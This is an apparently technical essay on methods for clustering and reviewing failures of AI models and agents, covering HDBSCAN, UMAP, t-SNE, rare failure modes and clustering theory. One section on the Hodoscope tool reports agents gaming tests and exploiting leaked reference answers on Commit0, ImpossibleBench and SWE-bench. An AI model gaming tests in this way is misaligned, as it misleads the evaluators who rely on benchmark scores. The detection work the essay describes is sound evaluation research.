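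HDBSCAN then groups the failures by their combined embeddings of question and error description. To name a larger cluster, Huang and colleagues use failures from near its centroid and from its edge. The centroid can be a slightly poor guide to what a cluster contains, because density-based clusters don't have to be round, and the centroid of a crescent-shaped cluster may lie outside it. In the merged cluster of 1,004 artificial failures, the centroid is at about 5.7, so all the central examples would be common failures. The edge examples matter more in such cases.

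To check the results, five people looked at sets of four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the intruder 93% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They also gave the descriptions average scores between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness. This is good evidence that the failures in a cluster have something in common, but weaker evidence that they share a cause, because the embedded text includes the question, and an intruder on a different topic could be easy to spot.

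Huang and colleagues also tested whether the clusters depend on HDBSCAN's settings. They tried minimum cluster sizes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and five values from 1 to 9 for the number of neighbours used in the core distance. For each pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting, they calculated the fraction of settings in which the pair shared a cluster. The average fraction was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on which of the four models they tested, and they conclude that the clusters are robust.

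That seems too generous at the lower end. A score of 0.55 means that two failures grouped together in at least one setting were, on average, separated or unassigned in nearly half of the settings. Some of this is unavoidable, since ten failures can't form a cluster by themselves when the minimum size is 12 or 15. But the average can also hide instability in small clusters, because a cluster of 50 contributes 1,225 pairs and a cluster of five contributes only ten.

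### Leaving a third to a half of failures unassigned

HDBSCAN labelled many of the model failures found by ProbeLLM as noise. The share was 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 37.5% for Ministral 14B, 45.6% for GPT-4o mini and 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model answered about 500 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 59% of them wrong, so HDBSCAN left roughly 150 of its 290 or so failures unclustered.

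A noise label means a failure had too few close neighbours under one embedding and one choice of settings. The failure may still be serious or share a cause with others. Failures with a common cause but varied wording are especially likely to be labelled noise, because their embeddings are spread thinly. The clusters therefore tend to overrepresent errors that look much the same each time.

This matters most when someone uses the clusters to estimate how common a problem is. A cluster of 30 failures would make up about 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's clustered failures but only 10% of all its failures. Even the 10% counts only the failures that HDBSCAN assigned to the cluster, and more cases of the same problem may be among the noise points. The unassigned failures do less harm when the goal is to find a few clear problems to fix, and excluding doubtful cases can make the clusters easier to understand.

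The acceptable amount of noise depends on this purpose. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) uses DBSCAN on a simulated population and treats the number of clusters as meaningless when more than 30% of the population is noise. All five of ProbeLLM's noise rates are above 30%. The threshold comes from a very different problem, but it is a reasonable basis for caution about interpreting the number of clusters when so many items fall outside them.

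Noise rates are also a poor way to compare methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's noise rate is 37.0%, compared with 60.9% for AutoDetect and 77.2% for PAIR, two earlier methods that generate test questions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that ProbeLLM's discoveries are cleaner. But Micro search deliberately generates variations on earlier questions, which easily creates dense regions. A region's density then reflects where the search concentrated as much as how often the model fails in ordinary use. PAIR was also built to attack models rather than map their failures, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

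*FailureScope* gives a cleaner comparison because it clusters the same 1,253 tasks using different embeddings, so the differences in noise came from the representation. HDBSCAN labelled 45.2% of tasks as noise when the embedding used only the task's text, 20.3% when it used only the pattern of which models failed, and 3.0% when it combined the two with most of the weight on the pattern. But the version with 3.0% noise also put 278 tasks, over a fifth of the total, into one cluster that needed splitting afterwards.

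One response to a high noise rate is to cluster the noise points again. *Pattern Intelligence* (2026), which looks for patterns in unpaid and underpaid medical bills, runs HDBSCAN a second time on the bills the first run left out. It also moves bills with weak cluster membership back to noise, so that doubtful cases don't blur a pattern. The second run can recover groups the first missed, but it may not recover failures whose descriptions have little in common.

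### Projecting the embeddings first

High dimensions are another likely reason for noise. In the earlier example of embeddings with 1,000 random entries between 0 and 1, the average distance between two failures is about 12.9, and nearly all distances are between 12.2 and 13.6. Among 1,000 such failures, a radius of 12 leaves almost all without a neighbour, while a radius of 14 makes them all neighbours. Real embeddings have more structure, but a few hundred failures are still very few for finding dense regions in 1,536 dimensions.

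Many evaluators therefore project the embeddings into fewer dimensions before clustering. Two popular methods are t-SNE, mostly used for two-dimensional plots, and UMAP, which FailureScope used to reduce its data to 30 dimensions. Both put much more weight on keeping each item's nearest neighbours close to it than on preserving larger distances. Huang and colleagues used UMAP to plot ProbeLLM's failures, but describe running HDBSCAN on the embeddings themselves.

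The strongest example in favour comes from *Using UMAP for Clustering*, in UMAP's documentation. It clusters images of handwritten digits, each consisting of 784 numbers. The adjusted Rand index in the table measures how well the clusters agree with the true digits, with 0 expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Images in a cluster | Agreement, all images | Agreement, clustered images only |
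|---|---|---|---|
| K-means with ten clusters | 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HDBSCAN after reduction to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis | 17% | 0.05 | 0.998 |
| HDBSCAN after reduction to two dimensions with UMAP | 99% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Without UMAP, HDBSCAN clustered only a few of the digit images, though almost perfectly. Running UMAP first, with the same HDBSCAN settings, produced useful clusters for nearly the whole collection. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) likewise reports that UMAP improves DBSCAN's results and makes them less sensitive to its settings. But digits fall into ten fairly distinct classes with thousands of examples each, and we can't assume that failures do.

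The objection is that projection can create the gaps that the clustering algorithm then finds. The mathematics of t-SNE shows how. For each failure *i*, it turns distances into affinities:

*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where *k* runs over all the failures except *i*. It then arranges the failures in the new space so that their affinities there, calculated with a slightly different formula, are as similar as possible. The scale σᵢ varies from failure to failure so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. It is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which removes much of the difference in density that HDBSCAN relies on.

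Adding a constant *C* to all the squared distances also does not change the formula's result, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose failures in the same group are 1 apart and failures in different groups are 2 apart. Adding 100 changes the squared distances from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture as before.

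Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that the strength of the original clusters can't be inferred from the plot. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one item as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a cluster. An unusual failure could therefore look like an ordinary member of a group before HDBSCAN runs. However, they cite earlier proofs that t-SNE preserves round clusters if they are separated well enough. t-SNE is therefore likely to keep real clusters, but it may also show clusters that aren't in the original data.

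Those proofs are about t-SNE, but UMAP has related problems. Its documentation warns that it doesn't fully preserve density and can create "false tears", which split one group into several. UMAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the output can still be clustered "with care", preferably with HDBSCAN, because the projected groups are often too irregular for k-means.

UMAP may have torn continuous data apart in a study of a neural network for radio receivers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) reports that clustering after UMAP assigned about 24,000 samples to 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, about 19,000 samples fell into 139 clusters, which were easier to interpret. Some of these corresponded to especially strong or weak signals. Signal quality varies continuously, so the data may not have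 had natural boundaries for over a thousand clusters. UMAP could also split failures that shade into one another.

UMAP settings that suit plotting also differ from those that suit clustering. To cluster the digits, UMAP's documentation uses 30 neighbours instead of the default 15, because small neighbourhoods can turn random variation into small clusters. It also sets the minimum distance between projected points to 0. FailureScope kept the defaults of 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1, so some of its finer divisions may come from the projection.

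An evaluator can check a suspicious gap in a UMAP projection against the original embeddings. If failures on opposite sides of the gap were nearest neighbours before the projection, UMAP probably created it. The evaluator can also rerun UMAP with a different random seed, which takes little compute. Clusters that disappear when the seed changes are not worth naming.

### Groups that are not round

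The case for density-based methods rests on the idea that related failures may form long or curved groups. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, build a measure of coherence on this idea. They link each item to its *k* nearest neighbours and define the manifold compactness of a group *S* as

*MC*(*S*) = (1 ÷ |*S*|) Σ *q*ᵢⱼ

where |*S*| is the number of items in the group, the sum runs over pairs inside it, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is one of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of an item's nearest neighbours that are in the same group. It doesn't matter how far apart the group's ends are.

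If each of the two long lines of errors has 100 failures and *k* = 8, every failure's nearest neighbours are on its own line, so grouping by error gives a compactness of 8. Cutting both lines in the middle, as k-means does, separates a few neighbours and lowers compactness to 7.8. The correct grouping therefore scores slightly better on compactness, although it scored much worse than the cut on average squared distance.

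Yu and colleagues tested the measure on photographs of faces by comparing broad groups with narrower ones inside them. The narrower groups should be more coherent, and compactness rose every time they narrowed a group. Variance should fall as coherence increases, but it was 36.2 for people with blond hair and 39.6 for men with blond hair. They also argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots show clearer clusters than plots made with principal component analysis, but this is weak support because t-SNE can show clear clusters where there are hardly any.

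They then turned the measure into a slice discovery method that looks for a group of limited size with high average loss and high compactness. On 886 settings from the dcbench benchmark, they measured the share of the top ten items that belonged to a planted slice. Their method scored 61.1% on rare slices and 47.4% on correlation slices, compared with 52.5% and 36.2% for Domino. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the groups' shape, because the new method also searches directly for high loss.

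The method also worked on text. For a classifier of toxic comments, it found a group of toxic comments on which accuracy was only 25.2%, compared with 61.2% for toxic comments overall. Most of the comments the researchers checked expressed support for minority groups, which suggests that the classifier wrongly treated this support as a sign that a comment was harmless.

Compactness doesn't distinguish a single group from several unrelated groups combined. If two unrelated groups each score 8, their union also scores 8, because every item's nearest neighbours are still in the set. Yu and colleagues limit the size of the slice, but this helps only if the two groups together exceed the limit.

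## Rare failures and noise points

Density-based methods leave some failures outside every cluster, and in ProbeLLM these made up about a third to a half of the total. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) called such items "noise" in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. The term describes only how an algorithm treated an item and doesn't mean the data are bad. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which applies HDBSCAN to recordings of brain activity, likewise notes that a segment labelled as noise isn't necessarily a noisy recording. According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, every noise point gets the label −1 and a membership strength of zero, whatever the reason it was left out of the clusters.

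For an agent that has to save a report, at least four kinds of failure could get that label:

| Kind of failure | Example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off accident | The network drops while the agent is saving the report | The error doesn't recur in similar tasks |
| Rare failure mode | The agent overwrites an older report if both have the same name | The error recurs when the names match |
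| Badly described common failure | The agent stops before saving, but the description dwells on the odd data in the spreadsheet | A better description puts it in an existing cluster |
| New behaviour | After an update, the agent emails the report instead of saving it | Similar cases appear only after the update |

Some noise points have little to do with how well the agent did the task. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues classified 940 failures and found that 3.1% concerned the software around the model and 1.9% concerned formatting. At those rates, 2,000 failures would include about 100 such cases, which could easily outnumber the cases of a rare failure mode. A cluster may not reflect an agent failure either. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark of bioinformatics research, set aside three clusters because they captured no agent failures.

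### Failure modes below the minimum size

The hdbscan documentation recommends setting the minimum cluster size, *m*, to the smallest group the user would want to call a cluster. The default in scikit-learn's *HDBSCAN* is 5. A failure mode with fewer than *m* cases in the data can't form its own cluster, so its cases become noise points or join a larger cluster.

A rare failure that joins a larger cluster is harder to notice than one labeled as noise, because the noise rate stays low. In *FailureScope*, HDBSCAN's first pass produced only 7 to 10 clusters and labeled no points as noise at almost every minimum cluster size. With so few clusters, a weakness that affects only three tasks would be very hard to see.

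A failure with *m* cases may still not form a cluster, because HDBSCAN also requires the cases to have enough close neighbours. The hdbscan library sets that number to *m* by default. In the documentation's example with handwritten digits, raising both numbers from 30 to 60 left only two clusters. Lowering the number of neighbours to 15, while keeping the minimum cluster size at 60, recovered most of the earlier clusters.

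The chance of reaching the minimum is easy to calculate. Suppose a failure mode makes up a share *p* of all failures, and an evaluator draws *n* failures independently. The mode then appears *np* times on average. With *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 2,000, that is about two cases. The chance of seeing at least *m* is

*P*(at least *m*) = 1 − Σⱼ (*n* choose *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where the sum runs over *j* from 0 to *m* − 1. In this example, the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cases are about 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.1% and 9.0%. Together they make 94.7%, so the chance of at least five cases is only 5.3%.

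| Minimum number of cases | Chance among 2,000 failures | Failures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 32% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 9,150 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 15,700 |

If the agent fails one run in five, collecting 9,150 failures takes about 46,000 runs. But a service with a million runs a day would produce about 200 cases of this failure mode daily.

These figures assume that every case lies close enough to the others to join their cluster. If a third of the cases have descriptions too unusual for that, the chance of a cluster of five among 2,000 failures drops from 5.3% to 1.2%.

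The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but benchmarks often run each task several times. Suppose the 2,000 failures come from 400 tasks that the agent failed five times each, and the failure mode depends entirely on the task. The chance of at least five cases rises to 33%, because one affected task supplies all five. But the chance of seeing no cases also rises, from 14% to 67%, and five failures on one task are weak evidence that the error occurs in others.

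Reading failures by hand can also miss rare failure modes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends an initial review of roughly 100 traces, but cautions that this can't give a stable estimate of a low failure rate. A sample of 100 failures has only a 10% chance of including a failure mode with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. In an example from the same work, a common tool error that the agent recovers from may deserve less attention than a rare error that invalidates an evaluation.

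### Hodoscope and relative density

Outlier detection works best when serious failures are isolated, and density-based clustering works best when they form crowded regions. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) instead look for behaviour that is much more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different kinds of task. In their announcement of the tool, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, they reason that reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task properly) is unlikely to look identical in every model.

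Hodoscope works on single actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, giving what the agent did and its likely reason. The summary leaves out file and project names, so that reading code in two different projects looks the same.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. t-SNE projects the vectors onto a two-dimensional map. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
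4. At each point on the map, Hodoscope estimates the density of each group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups.

With *K* groups, the result for group *g* at point *x* is

Δ_g(*x*) = *f*_g(*x*) − (1 ÷ (*K* − 1)) Σ *f*_h(*x*)

where the sum runs over the other groups *h*. Each density *f* is an average of small bell-shaped bumps, one for each of the group's actions, so a group doesn't get a higher density just because it has more actions.

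Suppose a region of the map for reading files contains 30% of one model's actions and 32% of the other models' actions, while an equally large region for something odd contains 2% and 0.1%. The differences are −2 and +1.9 percentage points, so the odd region stands out even though it has far fewer actions. But Δ is a difference, not a ratio. If the model spent 34% of its actions on reading files, that region's difference would be +2 and it would stand out slightly more than the odd one, although 34% is hardly unusual next to 32%.

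A reviewer can click on the highlighted regions or follow a ranked list. The list starts with the action that has the highest Δ. Hodoscope then repeatedly picks the action with the highest product of a Δ-based weight and the distance to the nearest action already picked. This prevents the list from filling up with near-copies.

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three testbeds. In two of them, the reference answers were accidentally accessible to the agent. The third, ImpossibleBench, uses coding tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. The last column gives the number of actions that match a strict rule for misbehaviour.

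| Testbed | Target group | Comparison group | Misbehaving actions in the target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5, 940 actions | 14 other models, 17,563 actions | 163 (17.3%) |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks, 26,375 actions | GPT-5 on the original tasks, 6,966 actions | 297 (1.1%) |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1, 4,006 actions | Four other models, 7,853 actions | 132 (3.3%) |

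The Commit0 loophole was previously unknown. After the maintainers closed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost between 12 and 13 percentage points. On the other two testbeds, Hodoscope recovered known problems. The researchers made each discovery in less than ten minutes, after inspecting at most 12 actions.

They also measured the rank of the first misbehaving action in each list, averaged over ten repetitions that each used a random half of the actions and a new projection.

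| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Density within the target group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance from earlier picks only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN with tuned settings | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random sampling | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Removing the summaries made Hodoscope no better than random sampling on SWE-bench, probably because the embeddings then reflected the projects' vocabulary. Summary quality mattered less, since older and cheaper models did almost as well. Processing all 11,855 SWE-bench actions with the default models cost about $35.

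The rank of the first misbehaving action slightly underestimates how many actions a reviewer must read to find misbehaviour, because it assumes that the reviewer recognises the action. Claude Opus 4.6 rated one of the SWE-bench actions as routine until Zhong and colleagues told it about the loophole. A person could make the same mistake, and the next example may be some way down the list. On ImpossibleBench, the first 20 actions contained an average of only 1.2 misbehaving ones.

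The two partial versions of Hodoscope give a rough test of whether serious failures are dense or isolated. One version picks actions far from earlier picks, which favours isolated ones, and it did worse than random sampling on all three testbeds. The other favours the target group's dense regions. It worked well on Commit0 and SWE-bench but took an average of 62 actions on ImpossibleBench, where ordinary actions also formed dense regions. The misbehaviour in these cases was therefore not isolated, but density alone didn't always distinguish it from ordinary actions. All three testbeds involve loopholes that agents used at least 100 times, so they can't show whether a serious failure that happens once or twice would look isolated.

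### Why HDBSCAN did worse

Zhong and colleagues also used HDBSCAN on the same map, with a different score. They clustered only the comparison group's actions, then scored each target action by how strongly it belonged to one of those clusters. Reviewers would start with the weakest members. The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the size with the best mean rank on each testbed. An evaluator couldn't choose the size this way in practice, because it requires already knowing which actions are misbehaviour. The best sizes were 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench, so no single size would have suited all three.

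The score's main weakness, which tuning couldn't fix, is that it ignores how the target group's own actions are distributed. If the target model takes one odd action once and another 100 times, and both fall outside the other models' clusters, HDBSCAN treats them alike. Hodoscope ranks the repeated action higher because the target group's actions are dense there.

hdbscan's scoring method also causes problems. Its source code gives every new item treated as noise a strength of exactly zero, so all such actions tie for first place. For other actions, the strength is the value of λ (1 ÷ distance) at which the action joins its cluster, divided by the highest λ in that cluster. Suppose an ordinary action joins at a distance of 0.1, and the cluster's closest members are 0.001 apart. Its strength is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01, which puts it near the top of the review list only because the cluster contains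 near-duplicates. Hodoscope's summaries are supposed to make equivalent actions look almost identical, so this probably happened often.

t-SNE distorts density, which is probably another handicap for HDBSCAN. Hodoscope is less affected because stretching a region of the map lowers every group's density there by the same factor, so the densest group stays the densest.

None of this fully explains the mean rank of 87 on SWE-bench. Breaking ties at random would give a rank near 29, as random sampling did. The much higher rank suggests that the misbehaving actions were less common near the top of the list than in the data as a whole, perhaps because they looked like other models' legitimate use of the same tools. The rank also had a standard deviation of 45 across repetitions.

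The comparison is slightly unfair to HDBSCAN because Hodoscope spreads its picks over the map and the HDBSCAN ranking doesn't. On ImpossibleBench, HDBSCAN's first 20 picks contained an average of 1.0 misbehaving actions, close to Hodoscope's 1.2, but its first misbehaving action came much later (20 against 4).

### Where relative density fails

Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group. Without one, it can only use density within the target group, which did badly on ImpossibleBench. Hodoscope also misses behaviour that is equally common in every group, because the densities cancel out. Behaviour that only some groups share can still show up. For example, if four of 14 comparison models use a loophole as often as the target model does and the other ten never use it, the average comparison density is 4/14 of the target's, so about 71% of the difference remains.

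A distinctive behaviour may not be a failure. For example, one model may debug differently from the others. Hodoscope leaves it to the reviewer to decide whether a behaviour is a failure.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour confined to very few runs may not form a visible region on the map. Misbehaviour made up only 1.1% of the target group's actions on ImpossibleBench, but that was 297 actions. By comparison, two cases among 2,000 failures would barely change the density anywhere.

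### Collecting more cases

One remedy is to oversample the conditions in which a failure seems likely. Suppose the failure mode with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 occurs only in tasks with duplicate file names, which produce 5% of all failures, so it accounts for 1 in 50 failures from those tasks. If an evaluator draws half of a sample of 2,000 failures from such tasks, the sample will contain about 20 cases instead of two, enough for a cluster. The failure mode would then look ten times as common as it is, so the evaluator has to give each failure from these tasks a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, which makes the 20 cases count as two.

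The same idea works for single answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to match the original model. This takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the growth of the largest probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. Both approaches require the evaluator to know which behaviour to look for.

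That suspicion can come from a single noise point. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues take one explained failure and build new tasks that keep its suspected trigger but change details such as the topic, data or output format. They count an error as recurring behaviour if it returns in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. Of 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met that standard, 26 recurred less often, 48 didn't recur, and 25 had too few new tasks to judge.

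Some of the 48 may not be accidents. An error that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of never appearing in nine attempts, three at each of three tasks. The proposed trigger may also have been wrong. Still, this test is the most direct way to separate a one-off accident from a rare failure mode, because it doesn't depend on enough similar cases turning up by chance.

An evaluator can review the noise points separately to find failures like this that are worth testing. Suppose HDBSCAN labels 800 of 2,000 failures as noise, including both cases of a rare failure mode. A random sample of 100 noise points has a 23% chance of including at least one of the two cases, compared with 10% for a random sample of 100 from all the failures. Clustering the noise points again, as *Pattern Intelligence* does, helps only if the failure mode has enough cases to meet the minimum cluster size in the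 second run.

*Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) assigns every noise point left by HDBSCAN to a cluster based on its nearest clustered neighbours. This could place a badly described example of a common failure in the right cluster, but it would also hide a rare failure mode or a new behaviour in an existing cluster.

New behaviour can also stay hidden if the evaluator keeps an old clustering. hdbscan's *Predicting clusters for new points* explains how to sort new items quickly by holding the clusters fixed. A new item can then join an existing cluster or become noise, but new items can't form their own cluster, however many arrive. If an agent update produced 500 failures of a new kind, the evaluator might see only a rise in the noise rate, so it makes sense to track that rate and cluster again when it jumps. Taxi's decision model, which sorts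 steps by written definitions, has a "none of these" option that can serve the same purpose, though Dar still considers this part of the system experimental.

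## How many failure modes there are

Whether a failure counts as new depends on how finely an evaluator has divided the old ones. If an agent should save a report and doesn't, "incomplete work", "file not delivered" and "stopped after planning the save" can all be correct names for what went wrong. They differ in how many other failures they cover and in the repair they suggest. Suppose an agent has failed 200 times:

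| Failure mode | Failures | Also covers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete work | 120 | Half-answered questions, skipped checks | Make the agent compare its work with the task before it finishes |
| File not delivered | 45 | Files saved to the wrong folder | Reject any run that ends without the requested file |
| Stopped after planning the save | 15 | Nothing else | Continue the run when a message announces an action but contains no tool call |

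All three repairs could be worth making. Someone planning the agent's next round of training might want five broad modes, while an engineer who maintains the software around the model might want fifty narrow ones.

Grouping failures by shared cause doesn't determine how many failure modes there are, because causes also come at several levels. The software may have ended the run because the model described its next action instead of taking it, and the model may do that because of its training. A practical rule is to split a group if its members need different repairs, and to merge groups that one repair would fix. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) similarly lets a developer count a failure as unseen if the existing fixes wouldn't address it.

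Published counts of failure modes vary widely. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, has 14 modes, while Li and colleagues' clustering produced 538 categories from at most 1,033 failed coding sessions. Some counts are still better than others, because a mode that mixes unrelated causes is wrong at any level of detail.

### Elbow, silhouette and BIC

An evaluator can't choose *k* for k-means just by minimising the total squared distance from failures to their centroids, because an extra centroid almost always lowers it, and it reaches zero when every failure has its own cluster. In the elbow method, the evaluator plots this total against *k* and picks the point where the curve stops falling steeply. David and colleagues chose five clusters in roughly this way.

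In the artificial data, the k-means objective is about 11,900 with one cluster, 3,348 with two, 1,597 with three and 834 with four. The clearest bend is at two, which is the true number of causes. But k-means isolates the rare failures only when *k* is four, so choosing the right number of clusters doesn't guarantee that they match the causes.

A bend also appears when there are no clusters. If failures are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into *k* equal pieces reduces the cost to 1/*k*² of its original value, which is 25% for two pieces, 11% for three and 6% for four. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that the curve for such data looks much like the curve for three clear groups. On test data with 25 groups, eight automatic versions of the elbow method gave estimates ranging from 3 to 38.

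The silhouette measures how well each failure fits its cluster. For failure *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and *b*ᵢ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

*s*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) ÷ max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

A failure's silhouette is near 1 when the failure is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative when it is closer to another cluster. The evaluator runs k-means with several values of *k* and keeps the *k* with the highest average silhouette. Because the formula requires at least two clusters, this method can't detect when all the failures belong together.

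For mixture models, the usual criterion is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = *p* ln(*n*) − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *p* is the number of free parameters, *n* is the number of failures, and *L* is the highest likelihood the model reaches. Lower values are better. Extra components raise *L* but also add parameters. For embeddings, the form of the covariance can dominate the result. With 1,000 failures and 1,536 dimensions, one more component adds about 10,600 to the first term if it has a single variance, and about 8.2 million if it has a full covariance matrix.

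These criteria can disagree even on simple data. Suppose there are 60 failures, each described by one number. In 20 of them, the agent never saved a report, and the values are spread evenly from −0.2 to 0.2. In another 20, it saved a report to the wrong folder, and the values range from 0.8 to 1.2. In the last 20, it converted a total at the wrong exchange rate, and the values range from 9.8 to 10.2.

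| Clusters | Average silhouette | Free parameters | ln(*L*) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (both kinds of missing report together) | 0.95 | 5 | −54.6 | 130 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 8 | −24.5 | 82 |

The silhouette score is better with two clusters because the exchange-rate errors are so far from the other groups that the gap between those groups hardly matters. BIC is better with three because a single bell curve fitted to both kinds of missing report puts much of its probability in the empty space between them. Both answers are reasonable, since "file not delivered" is a sensible failure mode and so are its two parts.

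Schubert found the same pattern on the data with 25 groups. The silhouette gave 21 because it did not separate some touching groups, while a corrected version of BIC gave 25. On evenly spread data with no clusters, the silhouette gave four clusters and the corrected BIC gave one.

With density-based methods, the evaluator still decides the number of clusters, but indirectly, by setting parameters other than *k*. On the 60 failures, DBSCAN with a minimum of three neighbours returns three clusters for any radius from about 0.02 to 0.6, two from there to 8.6, and one above that. In HDBSCAN, a minimum cluster size above 20 would rule out all three groups.

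### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

A better algorithm can't remove these choices entirely. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, treats a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between items and returns a division into clusters. The theorem is about three properties that such a function might have:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
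- **Richness:** for every possible division of the items, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** the clusters stay the same if distances within them shrink and distances between them grow.

No clustering function has all three properties. An example with four failures, A, B, C and D, shows why. Richness requires that some set of distances puts them all in one cluster. Consistency requires that shrinking those distances leaves the result unchanged, so the method must return one cluster whenever every distance is small enough, say at most 1.

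Richness also means that some distances produce two clusters, AB and CD. By consistency, the method must return these two clusters whenever the distances within the pairs are small enough, say at most 1, and the distances between the pairs are large enough, say at least 10.

Now suppose the failures in each pair are 0.1 apart and the two pairs are 1 apart. No distance is above 1, so the method returns one cluster. Multiplying every distance by 10 makes them 1 and 10, so the method returns two clusters. This contradicts scale invariance, because only the units have changed. Other thresholds lead to the same contradiction, because the distances within the pairs can start as small as necessary.

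Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg shows this by combining three stopping rules with single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest.

| Stop when | Property given up | What this means for failures |
|---|---|---|
| *k* clusters remain | Richness | The number stays at *k* even if a new failure mode appears |
| The next link is longer than a fixed distance | Scale invariance | A new embedding model may require a new threshold |
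| The next link is longer than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency | One unusual failure can cause two others to merge |

For example, if the fraction in the last rule is 0.25 and three failures are at 0, 3 and 10, the threshold is 2.5 and each failure is its own cluster. If the third failure is at 20 instead, the threshold is 5 and the first two merge, although neither has changed.

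Popular methods can lack more than one property. K-means fixes *k*, so it lacks richness, and Kleinberg proves that it also lacks consistency. In the proof, k-means correctly separates a large group from a small one. When the members of the large group then move closer together in two tighter halves, k-means splits the halves apart and groups the small group with one of them. HDBSCAN is scale-invariant, but its minimum cluster size rules out some divisions, so it lacks richness. It also lacks consistency, since pockets of near-duplicates inside a cluster can make it discard the rest of that cluster as noise.

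### Scoring clusterings instead

*Measures of Clustering Quality* (Ackerman and Ben-David, 2008) argues that the impossibility comes largely from Kleinberg's choice to put the requirements on the clustering method. Its counterexample to consistency starts with six good clusters. Shrinking distances within the clusters and increasing distances between them can arrange the six into three obvious groups. The division into six is no worse than before, but the division into three is now better, so a sensible method should be allowed to switch. *Clustering Redemption* makes a similar objection for when one cluster separates into two.

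Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the requirements to a quality measure, which scores any division of the data. Consistency now means only that a division's score never falls when distances within its clusters shrink and distances between them grow, though another division's score may rise more. In this form the three requirements are compatible, even with a fourth, that the score can't depend on the identity of particular items.

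Two of their measures show how much freedom this leaves. Relative margin is the average, over all items, of an item's distance from its own cluster's representative divided by its distance from the next nearest representative. Weakest link is the longest hop needed to get from one member of a cluster to another through its other members, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower is better for both.

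For the 60 failures, relative margin is about 0.04 with two clusters and 0.08 with three. Weakest link is 0.07 with two and 0.035 with three. Both measures meet all the requirements, but they give different answers for the best number of clusters. The reply shows that clustering quality is a coherent idea, but an evaluator still has to decide which kind of quality matters.

### Models whose clusters multiply

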